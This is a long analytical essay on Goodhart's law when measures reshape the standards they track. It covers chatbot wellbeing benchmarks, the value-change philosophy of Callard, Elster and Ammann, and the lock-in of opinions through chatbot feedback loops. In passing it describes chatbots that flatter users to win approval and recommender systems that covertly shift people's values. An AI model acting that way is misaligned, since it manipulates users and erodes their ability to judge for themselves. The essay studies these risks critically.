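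Governments may be open to capture too. The United Nations ranks countries by a Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whose account Nguyen reports, the committee behind the index published the ranking with a long report and warned loudly that it was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and worked to improve their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it. Law schools, by contrast, stood to lose applicants and money if they fell in their rankings, so the governments' response is better evidence that rank itself had come to matter, although ministers may simply have wanted good publicity.

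### Scoring chatbots for their effect on people's lives

AI researchers have begun to score chatbots on whether they help people live well. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,229 questions. Some questions have set answers, while others describe a realistic situation and have language models, acting as experts, grade the chatbot's advice. The best of 28 models scored 72 out of 100.

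The benchmark has seven dimensions. Five come from a Harvard programme led by Tyler VanderWeele, who chose things that nearly everyone wants for their own sake: happiness, health, meaning, character and close relationships. The sixth, financial stability, comes from a wider measure he proposed, and helps to sustain the others. The benchmark's makers, directed by a company called Gloo, added the seventh, faith and spirituality. They cite research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, showing that people active in a church tend to flourish more. VanderWeele regards a religious community as a pathway to flourishing, like work or family, and not as a component of it. The benchmark therefore turns something he considers a cause into part of the goal. Its makers reply that communion with God is often central to what religious people mean by flourishing. That is true, but the benchmark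 also scores chatbots for users who are not religious.

That choice affects the results because the overall score is a geometric mean, which penalises a low score on any dimension. With equal weights, a chatbot that scored 90 on six dimensions and 45 on faith would get about 82 overall, compared with 90 if faith were left out. Ten more points on faith would raise the overall score by about 2.4, while ten more on health would raise it by only about 1.2, so a developer who wanted a better score would start with faith.

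*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, October 2026) draws on many more views of what is good for people. It has 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, including 30 metrics adapted from the flourishing benchmark. Each metric covers one behaviour, classed as desirable or undesirable. One language model plays a teenager or an adult and tries to make the chatbot fail in a conversation of up to six turns. Another judges whether the behaviour occurred. In 48,540 conversations, the ten chatbots tested showed the desirable behaviour 68.7% of the time and avoided the undesirable behaviour 53.1% of the time. They did worst at supporting learning, where they avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 16.3% of conversations.

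The metrics came from existing benchmarks and from an open call aimed mainly at known experts and organisations. A language model drafted them and the project's own experts revised them. In one scenario, a learner who cannot decide between a design course and a programming course demands that the chatbot choose for her. The chatbot passes only if it invites her to weigh the options by her own interests; comparing the courses for her is not enough. This requirement treats making one's own decisions as part of living well. Many people believe that it is, but a learner who wanted the kind of advice a trusted aunt would give might disagree.

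Nineteen outside experts reviewed conversations for 18 of ImpactBench's metrics. A majority agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of cases, but some questioned the metrics themselves, asking whether a feeling of intimacy with an AI is always harmful and whether online friends count as "real-world" social connection. Better scoring cannot answer these questions, because they are about what is good for people. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that no idea of flourishing is universally accepted, and they invite experts and affected communities to propose further metrics. They also stress that ImpactBench scores a chatbot's behaviour, not what happens to its users.

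Even so, the public website condenses the results into a "nutrition label" with letter grades. GPT-5.6 Luna gets a B- overall for a score of 0.71, and Claude Sonnet 5 a C+ for 0.69. The chatbots' ranking also depends on the weights. Luna comes second at avoiding undesirable behaviour when every conversation counts equally, but fourth when every benchmark does. Readers can look up each metric behind a grade, but the history of the Human Development Index suggests that many will look only at the grade. A parent who chose a chatbot for her son by its letter grade would be adopting a simplified public measure in the way Nguyen describes.

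### Could a chatbot spread an idea of the good life?

Developers might go further and train chatbots on such scores. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suggest including objectives such as autonomy and learning in training. In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Ashton Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want companies to offer a mode that aims at users' long-term well-being instead of their immediate approval. They propose evaluating it by later outcomes, such as regret and progress towards goals, and with established questionnaires, including one on life satisfaction. Their case against present training is strong, since a chatbot that flatters people to please them serves nobody's idea of a good life, but a new objective also has to be based on some idea of a good life.

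Suppose Tom had asked a chatbot whether to have his operation. If its developers had trained it to raise life satisfaction, it might have helped him stay content at home. Trained on a list of functionings, it would have been more likely to urge him to go ahead, and trained on ImpactBench, it would have been more likely to ask what mattered to him and leave the decision to him. A friend, who advises only a few people, might reasonably have given any of these answers. But one chatbot could give millions of people advice that leans the same way, and some of them might in time judge their own lives by criteria they never saw.

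This last step is conjecture. Ashton Anderson and colleagues cite research in which people readily took personal advice from chatbots, but their well-being did not improve. People can take advice about an operation without adopting the adviser's idea of a good life. Users may also hear different ideas from their families and rival chatbots.

The proposed mode has some safeguards. Users would have to choose it, the chatbot would state its objectives and give reasons when it disagreed with a user, and users could overrule it. These safeguards would help Tom if he disliked the advice, but they would do less for someone whose standard had already moved towards the chatbot's, because she would see no reason to overrule it.

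## Whether Goodhart's law still applies when the measure shapes the goal

One can argue that Goodhart failures cannot occur when a measure constitutes its goal. On this argument, a Goodhart failure occurs when a measure diverges from its goal, and a measure that constitutes its goal cannot diverge from it, just as a metre cannot differ from 100 centimetres. If someone has come to share her chatbot's idea of a good life, then nothing would be wrong with its advice.

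The argument is even stronger in the model used by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, where all the harm comes from discrepancies between measure and goal. If the measure is the whole goal, every discrepancy is zero, so the two correlate perfectly however few candidates one selects. In high jumping, for example, the goal is to clear a higher bar, so an athlete who trains for years to do that has not neglected some truer form of the sport.

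A defender of the argument can also answer people who say the old standard was better by pointing out that it came from an outside influence too. If teachers at the imaginary school once valued reading for pleasure because their training colleges told them to, it is hard to see why the colleges should have an authority that published scores lack. The defender can add that nobody will be left to make this complaint once everyone who held the old standard has retired.

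### Is every Goodhart failure a gap between a measure and a goal?

Manheim and Garrabrant define the failure that way, and so does *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on the limits of optimising general-purpose AI. But Goodhart's original remark was about statistical regularities and did not mention a goal. Suppose a parliament had defined a central bank's success as 8% annual growth in the money stock. Even if the bank met that target, the old relation between money growth and inflation could still break down, leaving shoppers with higher prices.

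In Goodhart's own sense, the law can hold even when the measure is the whole goal. A broken correlation between the measure and another quantity is a failure only if somebody still cares about that other quantity. Somebody usually does, because the people who adopt a measure as their goal are rarely the only people it affects.

A measure can change the standard and suffer an ordinary Goodhart failure at the same time. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, an article on European law and recommender systems, describes both in universities. Researchers whose livelihood depends on measurable output change their behaviour in ways that make the measure less accurate, and they also change their expectations of what counts as quality. The article treats this as obvious and offers no new evidence for it.

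### Where a gap can remain

The claim that a constitutive measure cannot diverge from its goal holds only at the top of the scale that runs from mere evidence to the whole standard. If people give the measured result M a weight w and everything else they value, V, the remaining weight, then

M − G_M = (1 − w)(M − V).

At w = 0.8, a fifth of the original gap remains. If M and V differ, the gap closes completely only at w = 1, which is rare except for statuses created by a rule, such as "priority hospital". Most law school deans signed a letter against their own ranking, and OpenAI's engineers discarded a benchmark on which their models scored well. Judging by what they said, both groups were far from w = 1.

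In a hypothetical example with lower weights, a newspaper ranks two schools on test scores alone, so it always puts school A first. Parents also care about access, or how well a school serves children from poor families. At first they weight tests and access equally, but after some years of reading the ranking, they give tests a weight of 0.8 and access 0.2.

| | Tests | Access | Value with equal weights | Value with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 |
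|---|---|---|---|---|
| School A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 80 |
| School B | 70 | 80 | 75 | 72 |

Parents used to prefer School B by ten points and now prefer School A by eight, though neither school has changed. Their preference switched when the weight on tests passed two-thirds.

By the earlier standard, A is still the worse school. A parent who moved away before the ranking began would notice this gap when she returned.

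The ranking also differs from what parents want now, because they still care a little about access. Suppose A closes its access programme and spends the money on coaching, so that its test score rises to 98 and its access score falls to zero. A's lead in the ranking grows, but its value to today's parents falls from 80 to 78.4. This is an ordinary Goodhart failure, and one can see it without using the old standard. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* explains why a measure nearly always leaves something out. Its designers have limited time and money, and some outcomes arrive too late to include. Journal editors, for example, would like to know whether a study will replicate, but they have to decide whether to accept it before they can find out.

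The last gap is between the new standard and the purpose of schooling. Neither set of weights reflects what becomes of the pupils. If A's former pupils are good at tests but bad at running their own lives at thirty, parents have grounds to reject the new weights, even if every parent in the district holds them. But if most of the children admitted through B's access programme had left without learning to read, parents may have been right to give the access score less weight.

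### Why growing agreement is weak evidence

The newspaper could survey parents and truthfully report that their opinion of the two schools used to contradict its ranking and now matches it. The two match because parents changed how much weight they give to different qualities of a school, so the match is not evidence for or against tests as a basis for ranking schools. The newspaper might well still present it as proof that the ranking is sound.

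*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, the abstract of a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, raises the same question of cause and effect about metrics in AI. The talk uses the example of the Watt governor, which adjusts the supply of steam to a steam engine in response to the engine's speed. Steam and speed are related because of this feedback. Likewise, one has to know whether the ranking changed in response to the parents or the parents changed in response to the ranking.

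Medicine has a version of this problem in which the goal stays fixed. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours because they have the best predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients it would help more.

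In a hypothetical example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with treatment and 20% without it. Accuracy here is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting a tie as half. It is 60% when everyone receives treatment. It rises to 71% when patients with fast-growing tumours no longer receive treatment, because more of the patients with poor forecasts die.

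A helpful model can also look less accurate once it is used. If doctors give an effective drug to the people a model rates as likely to have a heart attack, many of the predicted heart attacks don't happen, and the model's accuracy appears to fall. van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a fall is sometimes what one should want. Their cancer example is hypothetical, but in their simulations harmful models kept their accuracy without extreme assumptions about treatment.

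The hospital could still discover its mistake by counting deaths. The parents have no such check, because their idea of what to count has changed. An extension of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's power-law example shows how far a goal must shift to hide a failure. The best of the selected candidates, with a true score of 1, averaged 6 on the measure, and the worst, with a true score of 0, averaged 6.67. If people come to give the measured score a weight of 0.8 and the original goal 0.2, they value the best candidates at 5 and the worst at 5.33, so they prefer the worst. This happens whenever the measured score's weight is above 0.6. When a measure becomes part of the goal, the original failure therefore remains, but the change can stop people from noticing it.

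### Steiner's version without true values

All these gaps depend on comparing the measure with some standard or purpose, and one may doubt that any standard or purpose is the right one. Charlie Steiner tried to restate Goodhart's law without assuming a right one in *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of posts he began in 2021 about AI systems that learn what people value and then act on it. He calls the usual version of the law Absolute Goodhart, because it compares what the system has learned with a person's True Values. In the closing post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, he objects that people are physical systems and have no such values stored inside them. To infer what someone wants, an observer has to choose a model of that person, and several models may fit the same facts. For example, a model in which a reluctant addict wants heroin and one in which he doesn't may both fit everything he has done.

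*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes a similar position on goals in general. It argues that whether a system has a goal depends on how well a formal model fits the system, and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

Steiner's replacement, Relative Goodhart, compares interpretations of a person's values. Pushing hard to make the world good according to one interpretation will often make it bad according to others. Suppose an AI system has ten models of what a man likes to eat. Nine of them rate a strange new meal at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000. The average is 101.8, so a system that maximised the average would serve the meal. Steiner thinks the disagreement is a reason to avoid it, because it suggests that it makes no sense to speak of the man's preferences in that situation. He would give the pessimistic models more weight.

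This works quite well for the two schools if we treat the old and new weights as two interpretations of what parents want. School B is worth 75 under the old weights and 72 under the new. School A is worth 65 and 80, but 49 and 78.4 after it closes its access programme, so pressure to raise the test score has almost doubled the gap between its two values. A cautious judge who went by each school's lower value would choose B without deciding which weights are correct.

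But the method works only if somebody keeps the old weights among the interpretations. If a system learned only from what parents say today, every model that fits their answers might give tests a weight of 0.8. The models would then agree on A, and Relative Goodhart would detect no problem. Steiner mainly considers several interpretations of the same people, and much less a measure that changes the people between one interpretation and the next.

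He would let people's own preferences about how they want to be interpreted, which he calls meta-preferences, decide among the models. This is circular, since a system has to interpret people to find out how they want to be interpreted, but he accepts that. The circularity is a bigger problem when the measure shapes the goal, because years of rankings could also lead parents to want others to judge them by numbers.

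### Objections from Steiner's readers

One reader saw nothing wrong with preferences that vary with a person's surroundings, as long as they are coherent within each setting and the person has coherent preferences about which setting to be in. Someone who prefers apples when holding an orange, and oranges when holding an apple, is inconsistent in the ordinary way. Steiner replied that people aren't coherent even within one setting. The reader's second condition is the harder one to meet when a measure has changed a standard. Parents might vote to abolish the ranking under their old weights but to keep it under their new ones.

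Another reader thought the posts showed only that true values are hard to infer, not that they don't exist. He added that Goodhart's law doesn't need them to exist. A proxy can fail even in the best case, where there is a true goal to aim at, so without one the difficulty remains and probably gets worse. This is a good defence of the law as a warning to engineers, though calling the difficulty worse also requires some standard. It doesn't answer Steiner's question in reply about how to say that an AI system has gone wrong when there is no unique standard to judge it by.

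A commenter in a later discussion argued more bluntly that without true values there would be no alignment problem. This is close to the no-divergence argument, and Relative Goodhart is a fair answer to it. If a system acts on one reading of what people want and the result is terrible on all the other readings, it has created a problem, whether or not any of the readings is true.

The most serious objection, raised by a reader of *Goodhart: Endgame*, is that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past and people want AI to invent things. Advice to stay where the interpretations agree then doesn't help much. The post also lists as unsolved how an AI system could compare preferences across different models of the world. Comparing 72 with 65 was easy only because both sets of weights used the same invented scale.

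### Does an earlier standard only move the problem up a level?

A defender of the no-divergence argument can also reply that appealing to an earlier standard or to the purpose of schooling wouldn't settle the matter. If there is no fact about which standard is right today, there is also no fact about which earlier year's standard to return to, or whose account of the purpose to accept.

Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* when no way of acting is best according to every evaluation the person could come to hold. In one of their examples, Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her some fast food. It is unclear which instruction the assistant should follow. Carroll and colleagues suspect there may be no definitive account of what is optimal when preferences change.

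The reply refutes the claim that one of the two schools is simply better. School B is better for people who give tests a weight below two-thirds, and school A is better for people who give them more. Parents once used equal weights, but that doesn't make equal weights correct. Appealing to a purpose helps somewhat more than appealing to a date, because people can check a purpose against what happens to the pupils. They would still have to agree on which facts about a life matter, and some of them will have formed their views on that at a school that published its scores.

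Some verdicts hold even when it is uncertain which standard to use. When A gave up its access programme for eight more points on tests, it became a worse school by any standard that gives tests a weight below five-sixths. That includes the standards parents held before and after the ranking, and every standard in between, so we can reach the verdict without choosing among them. If A had closed the programme and gained no points, it would have been worse by every standard except one that counted only tests.

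The reply also undermines the argument it was meant to defend. If no standard has special authority, neither does today's, yet the no-divergence argument depends on judging the measure by today's standard alone. The ranking would still agree with what parents now think, but that agreement would no longer be a reason to stop worrying.

Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic despite their result, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change without any theory of what is optimal, by aiming for help that is acceptable. Before ordering the burger, a friend of Alice's would probably ask why she had changed her mind. One could ask the parents the same thing. Whether they had watched what became of the pupils or had only read the same table every year seems more relevant than which set of weights came first.

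## When a change of standards is corruption and when it is legitimate

People can arrive at a new standard in different ways. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects that he is missing something, because his friend loves the music. He listens attentively for several weeks, goes to more concerts, and comes to love jazz. In Aesop's fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes, decides that they are sour, and stops wanting them. The two cases look alike from outside because both Daniel and the fox have sincerely changed their judgment, but most people would say that Daniel has learned something and the fox has fooled himself.

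The philosopher Agnes Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, calls efforts like Daniel's *aspiration*. She adapts a puzzle from another philosopher, Galen Strawson. If Daniel's love of jazz follows from what he already valued, he has not acquired a new value. If it doesn't, it seems merely to have happened to him. She answers that people often have an inkling of a value before they fully grasp it. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), she calls such a person's reasons "proleptic". He acts on them knowing that his appreciation is defective and wanting to improve it.

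On this account, the later Daniel has authority over the earlier one. He goes to concerts because of what he wants now, but whether he is making progress depends on how someone who already understood jazz would hear the music. Callard contrasts the aspirant with a patient, who knows she wants a cure and can leave the rest to her doctor. Daniel, as an aspirant, cannot be sure he wants to love jazz until he loves it, and nobody else can do the listening for him.

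A review of her book, *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, objects that her aspirants respect their pursuits intellectually but have no desire to engage in them. Daniel may simply have enjoyed the third concert more than the first. He would then need no special kind of reason, but he would still have changed by paying attention to the music.

When Aesop's fox could not reach the grapes, he decided they were sour without learning anything about them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster calls this *adaptive preference formation*, in which people unconsciously adjust their wants to what they can get. He used the idea to argue against the view that a society does well if it satisfies people's wants. On that view, the fox loses nothing when he is kept from the grapes, although he dislikes them only because he cannot have them. Similarly, parents might stop caring about music because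 no school in their district teaches it any more.

Five tests might distinguish Daniel's change from the fox's: whether the person would have approved of the change beforehand, whether they approve of it afterward, whether it came about through reasons they could inspect, whether it serves the goods of the practice, and whether people can still challenge and reverse it.

### Approval before and after

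A person's earlier self is a good judge in one respect, because the influence has not yet affected her. Suppose a system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He would have refused if anyone had asked him at the start, and his later enthusiasm cannot cancel that refusal.

But Callard points out that people can approve of a new value only on the basis of values they already have. Suppose a dean values scholarship, good teaching and a healthy budget, and wonders whether she should also value access for poor students. If her three values don't require it, she has no grounds for approving the change. Even if she concludes that access would fit well with her other values, she has learned only that she *ought* to value it, and she may still not value it. A test of earlier approval therefore favours values that were implicit in the old ones. It would also condemn a bigot's change of heart if nothing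 in his old outlook supported it.

Callard's own account gives a reason to ask the later person instead. Only someone who can hear what is going on in a jazz solo can judge whether learning to hear it was worthwhile. But the later person's approval isn't enough to show that the change was legitimate, because the fox also approves of his new opinion that the grapes are sour.

The philosopher Marilyn Friedman describes a harder case, a woman brought up to believe that a wife should obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, but she wants to be rid of such disobedient wants. Her considered judgement favours obedience, but that judgement is a product of her upbringing. Reflecting again may not help, because the standard she would use comes from the same upbringing.

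Requiring approval both before and after a change would exclude Bob's, but would still allow gradual ones. Suppose one of the imaginary raters of chatbot answers accepts any shift of up to one point in her ideal level of confidence, but would refuse a shift of ten. Her ideal moves by half a point each round, so she approves of every step both before and after it. After twenty rounds, her ideal has gone from 50 to 60, a change she would have refused at the start.

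Approval after the change is still useful evidence, but disapproval is more useful. A teacher who now regrets spending ten years raising test scores has reached that judgement despite pressure from her surroundings. If she were pleased with the change, that pressure alone might explain her opinion.

### Reasons a person could inspect

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman judges a desire by its history. He asks whether the person resisted the process that gave her the desire, or would have resisted it had she paid attention. Her ability to reflect must be unimpaired, and she must not be deceiving herself. This test separates the opening cases well. Daniel can think back over every concert and still love jazz. If the fox noticed that he had called the grapes sour only because they were out of reach, he could hardly go on believing it.

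Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, tries to identify exactly what is wrong with the fox's change. Elster had contrasted it with *character planning*, in which people deliberately adjust their wants to their limits, but Colburn thinks he never explained the difference satisfactorily:

- The difference cannot be that the fox's change has a cause, because deliberate planning has causes as well.
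- It cannot be that the fox's change is unconscious, because hunger also arises unconsciously and nobody thinks it threatens a person's autonomy.
- It cannot be that planners bring their wants into line with higher-level wants, because the obedient wife does the same.

His own answer is *covert influence*, an influence that explains someone's preference only while she does not know about it. Suppose a cinema flashes pictures of ice cream too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience leaves wanting some. They think they want it for the taste. Once they learn about the pictures, they may find an independent reason to want ice cream, or they may disown the craving. Either way, the pictures alone no longer explain a preference they sincerely hold. An influence that someone merely hasn't thought about is not covert. A geneticist may never have asked herself why she chose cancer research over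 a career as a pianist, but she could give a good answer if someone asked.

This suggests an experiment on chatbot style. Researchers could find readers who have come to prefer answers with headings, and tell half of them that the preference probably came from chatbots trained to please raters. Readers who like headings because they help them find things should keep the preference, but those who took headings as a sign of careful thought might lose it. If many did, the chatbots' influence would have depended on readers not knowing about it.

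Yet some bad influences are open. A dean may know that she began to admire high test scores after the trustees tied her budget to the school's rank, and accept this as normal. Colburn says that freedom from covert influence is necessary for independence, but leaves open whether it is enough. Christman's test has a related difficulty, because the obedient wife might examine her upbringing and find nothing to resist. To exclude her, one has to say that her upbringing impaired her ability to reflect. But most children learn to value honesty before they can assess the reasons for it, and few people call that impairment. Deciding which upbringings impair reflection requires much the same judgement that the test was supposed to replace.

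### The goods of a practice

Standards for law schools or good prose belong to many people, who join and leave over the years, so there may be no single earlier or later self to consult. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre offers a test that fits such cases better in *After Virtue* (1981). He describes a child who learns chess because an adult pays him in sweets. While the child plays only for the sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. In time he may start to care about the analysis and imagination that chess requires, and cheating cannot give him those. MacIntyre calls these goods *internal* to the practice, and calls sweets, money and prestige *external*, because people can also get them in other ways.

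By a test based on this distinction, a change of standard is legitimate if it helps people achieve the internal goods, and corrupt if it sacrifices them to external ones. Surgery is an example of a legitimate change. Before anaesthetics came into use in the 1840s, surgeons prized speed because the patient was awake and in agony. Afterwards they could give more weight to careful work. Both before and after the change, surgeons wanted their patients to survive and recover, and the new standard served that aim better once anaesthetics were available.

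MacIntyre's account also explains why practices are vulnerable to rankings. Teaching law needs an institution to pay for it, and an institution has to care about money and status, so a law school can hardly ignore a ranking that affects both, even if its professors ignore it.

But some good changes come from outside a practice. An experiment on patients who never agreed to take part may produce as much knowledge as one on volunteers, but medical researchers now regard it as a bad experiment because of what they owe to patients. Members of a practice may also disagree about which goods are internal to it. Some think that opening the profession to poor students is part of good legal education, while others see it as a worthy social aim that law schools may or may not pursue.

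### Room to change back

People can apply the remaining test without agreeing on which standard is right. If they might be mistaken about what makes a school good, they need a way to find out, and a nearby school with a different standard gives them one. A parent who sees pupils flourish at a school that publishes no test scores has evidence she could not get from reading published scores. It also helps if she can act on that evidence without giving up much.

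Reversibility alone is a poor guide, however. The fox would probably eat the grapes if someone lowered the vine, so his self-deception is easy to undo. But Daniel can no longer hear jazz as the dull noise it once was to him. And few people would want slavery to survive somewhere so that its opponents could keep comparing life with and without it. It seems better to require that people can question a change and stop it while it is happening, and that those who hold a rival view can express it and live by it where this harms nobody else.

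### Ammann's value change problem

The researcher Nora Ammann, who devised the example of Daniel, has applied these questions to AI. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she argues that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Her argument has three premises: people's values are malleable, some changes are acceptable and others are not, and AI systems are increasingly able to influence how values change. An abstract for a 2023 workshop, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, makes the same case.

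The duty not to prevent legitimate change makes the problem much harder. Without it, developers could have a system serve whatever each user valued at the start. But Carroll and colleagues found that doing so can lock people into their early preferences. By Ammann's standard, a system that kept Daniel away from jazz to protect his old taste would have wronged him.

Ammann judges a change of values by how it happened, not by the values that result. She asks how far the person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. To show why this matters, she describes two other people who come to love jazz as Daniel does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Finley watches a few jazz videos that a recommender system suggests, then many more, and is obsessed within weeks. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate,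 Elsa's illegitimate and Finley's ambiguous. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley had no earlier inkling about jazz to follow up, and the company behind the system chose its suggestions largely to make money.

The test gives no clear answer in Finley's case, and most AI cases will probably resemble it, so the test is of limited use to developers. It does identify features they could change, such as whether users can see why a video appears and turn the suggestions off. Ammann also accepts the drawback that the test would generally rule out pressing a button that instantly made everyone in the world peaceful, because nobody could direct the change or back out of it.

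*Constructive Alignment* goes further and proposes five constraints on a system that tries to improve people's lives:

- *Inner coherence*: it should not set people's immediate wants against their long-term goals, identity or values beyond a set limit.
- *Reflective endorsement*: people should not regret the whole course of events when they look back from the end.
- *Bounded influence*: their preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have been.
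- *Epistemic integrity*: on average, the system should not make their factual beliefs less accurate where their preferences depend on those beliefs.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less certain the system is about what people want, the more it should keep their options open.

Reflective endorsement is a form of later approval, so a system could pass it by changing the people who judge it. The limit on influence is there partly to prevent this. It is supposed to limit the speed of change, but at every step the formula caps how far people are from where they would have been without the system. Suppose the cap is 5 points and the raters would otherwise have stayed at 50. Their drift of half a point a round reaches the cap after ten rounds, yet a jump to 54 in a single round would pass. Comparing each round with the one before would fix this.

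Choosing the comparison is harder. The paper suggests that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor, and concedes that "no intervention" is the wrong baseline for someone whose existing path includes addiction or discrimination. It may also be hard to estimate how people's standards would have developed without chatbots once nearly everyone uses them. Distance also doesn't measure the kind of change, so Daniel and Elsa could use up the same allowance.

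Epistemic integrity looks easiest to apply, because it concerns factual errors that researchers can check. The paper cites an earlier finding by the same authors that students' educational preferences changed when their mistaken theories about learning were corrected. A law school applicant might similarly care about small differences in rank because she thinks employers do. If good evidence on salaries changed her mind, her preference rested on a mistake. But if she still wanted the higher-ranked school for its own sake, correcting her factual beliefs would not settle whether her standard was a good one.

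### Opinions that lock in

A chatbot could weaken the last of the five tests without silencing anyone. If users teach it their opinions and then treat its answers as independent confirmation, rival views may disappear even though nobody has refuted them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines *lock-in* as a state in which some beliefs or values become dominant and persistent while the alternatives shrink or vanish.

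The mathematical model contains one chatbot and a number of users, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. In every round, each user takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement and also tells the chatbot their current estimate. The chatbot combines these estimates and reports the result. Each user treats the report as new evidence, although it partly reflects their own earlier estimate. The chatbot makes the same mistake with the users' estimates, which partly reflect its earlier reports.

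The outcome depends on how much the chatbot and its users trust each other. Let λ₁ be the weight the chatbot gives to each user's opinion and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the chatbot's, where a weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. With 100 users, each trip round the loop multiplies the influence of old opinions by 100λ₁λ₂. If both weights are 0.09, the factor is 0.81, so old opinions fade, new measurements accumulate, and everyone approaches the truth. If both weights are 0.11, the factor is 1.21, and after twenty trips an old opinion counts about 45 times as much as it did. New evidence arrives at a steady rate and can't keep up with this growth, so the group becomes more and more certain of a wrong answer that began as a few chance errors.

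Very little trust is needed to cross that line, but the model leaves out much that would hold people back. Its users don't talk to each other or check facts, and its chatbot learns only from them. Qiu and colleagues also note that people may trust a source less when it speaks for a larger crowd, so having millions of users does not guarantee lock-in. Standards also differ from the beliefs in the model because there may be no true value to miss. The part of the model that carries over to standards is the false appearance of independent support. If a million people and their chatbot all prefer long answers, their agreement may reflect far fewer independent judgements than it seems to.

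Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions taken from a debating forum on Reddit. The opinions covered four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round the simulated people consulted an "expert", which was the same model summarising their own views. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinion on all four topics ended close to one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9. This shows that such a loop can produce agreement without new evidence. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the expert, and language models may defer more easily than people do.

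Their evidence from real users is mixed. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in a year of messages from 167,062 people who used ChatGPT through a public website. On their main measure, variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend also worsened at each of the three switches to a newer model version for which data were available. Among the most active 1% of users, updates were associated with lower variety on all six measures, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

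Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. Messages also show what people ask a chatbot about, which is not the same as what they believe. For example, someone may stop asking about religion because they have found a priest to talk to.

### The tests applied to four cases

The entries below are judgements based on the evidence for each case. The entries for law schools and prose assume that the standard changed, which nobody has proved.

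| Case | Would earlier judges approve? | Do later judges approve? | Could people inspect the reasons? | Does it serve the practice's own goods? | Can people challenge and reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores as merit in law schools | Many would not | Divided | Partly | Disputed | Yes, at a cost |
| "Delve" in speech | Probably indifferent | Divided | Mostly not at first | Hardly affects them | Yes |
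| A benchmark replaced after an audit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot style as the norm for good prose | Many would not | Probably | Mostly not | Disputed | For now |

The benchmark case passes every test, largely because the goal stayed the same. An audit led OpenAI to abandon SWE-bench Verified, but engineers still wanted to know how well AI systems could program. OpenAI published its reasons, so others could check them, and it later abandoned the replacement too.

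The tests give conflicting results for "delve". Hardly anyone in the picture game noticed that the chatbot favoured certain words, so most participants could not have inspected its influence without help. Yet podcast speakers dropped "delve" within a few years, and little of value depended on it. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether the rise of such words is ordinary language change or the work of AI, noting that printing and the telephone also changed how people use language. That question is factual, but whether the answer matters is a question of values, because people also pick up words from their friends without noticing, and hardly anyone objects. Anderson and colleagues do see a parallel with worries that chatbots could shape moral beliefs. Someone might reasonably accept hidden influence on her vocabulary but not on her morals. She would then be judging how important each is,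 and the test of inspectable reasons does not settle that.

Evidence could settle all but one of the disputes in the law school case. Researchers could find out whether students with higher test scores become better lawyers for their clients, and whether professors who admire high scores would still do so if the scores no longer affected rank. Suppose the answer to both questions is yes, and the candidate with 163 would win slightly more cases than the former soldier with 161. People could accept all this and still disagree about whom to admit, because some think a law school should also open the profession to people who would otherwise be shut out. They cannot use MacIntyre's test to settle that disagreement until they agree on what legal education is for.

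How easily the change can be reversed also depends on the school. Ignoring the rankings is riskier for a school ranked 90th than for Yale. That difference is a matter of fact, but it takes a value judgement to decide how risky dissent can be before a standard no longer counts as open to challenge.

Chatbot prose would be the most contested case if readers came to treat it as the norm. In one example from Abdulhai and colleagues, a student had written that self-driving cars might sound like something out of *Back to the Future*. A chatbot asked to expand the essay cut the film reference and wrote of a "relentless pursuit of technological advancement" instead. Experiments could show which version readers understand better, remember longer, or prefer once they know where it came from. They could not show how much it matters that an essay sounds like the person who wrote it, or whether making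 each essay a little easier to read would be worth a loss of variety across thousands of them.

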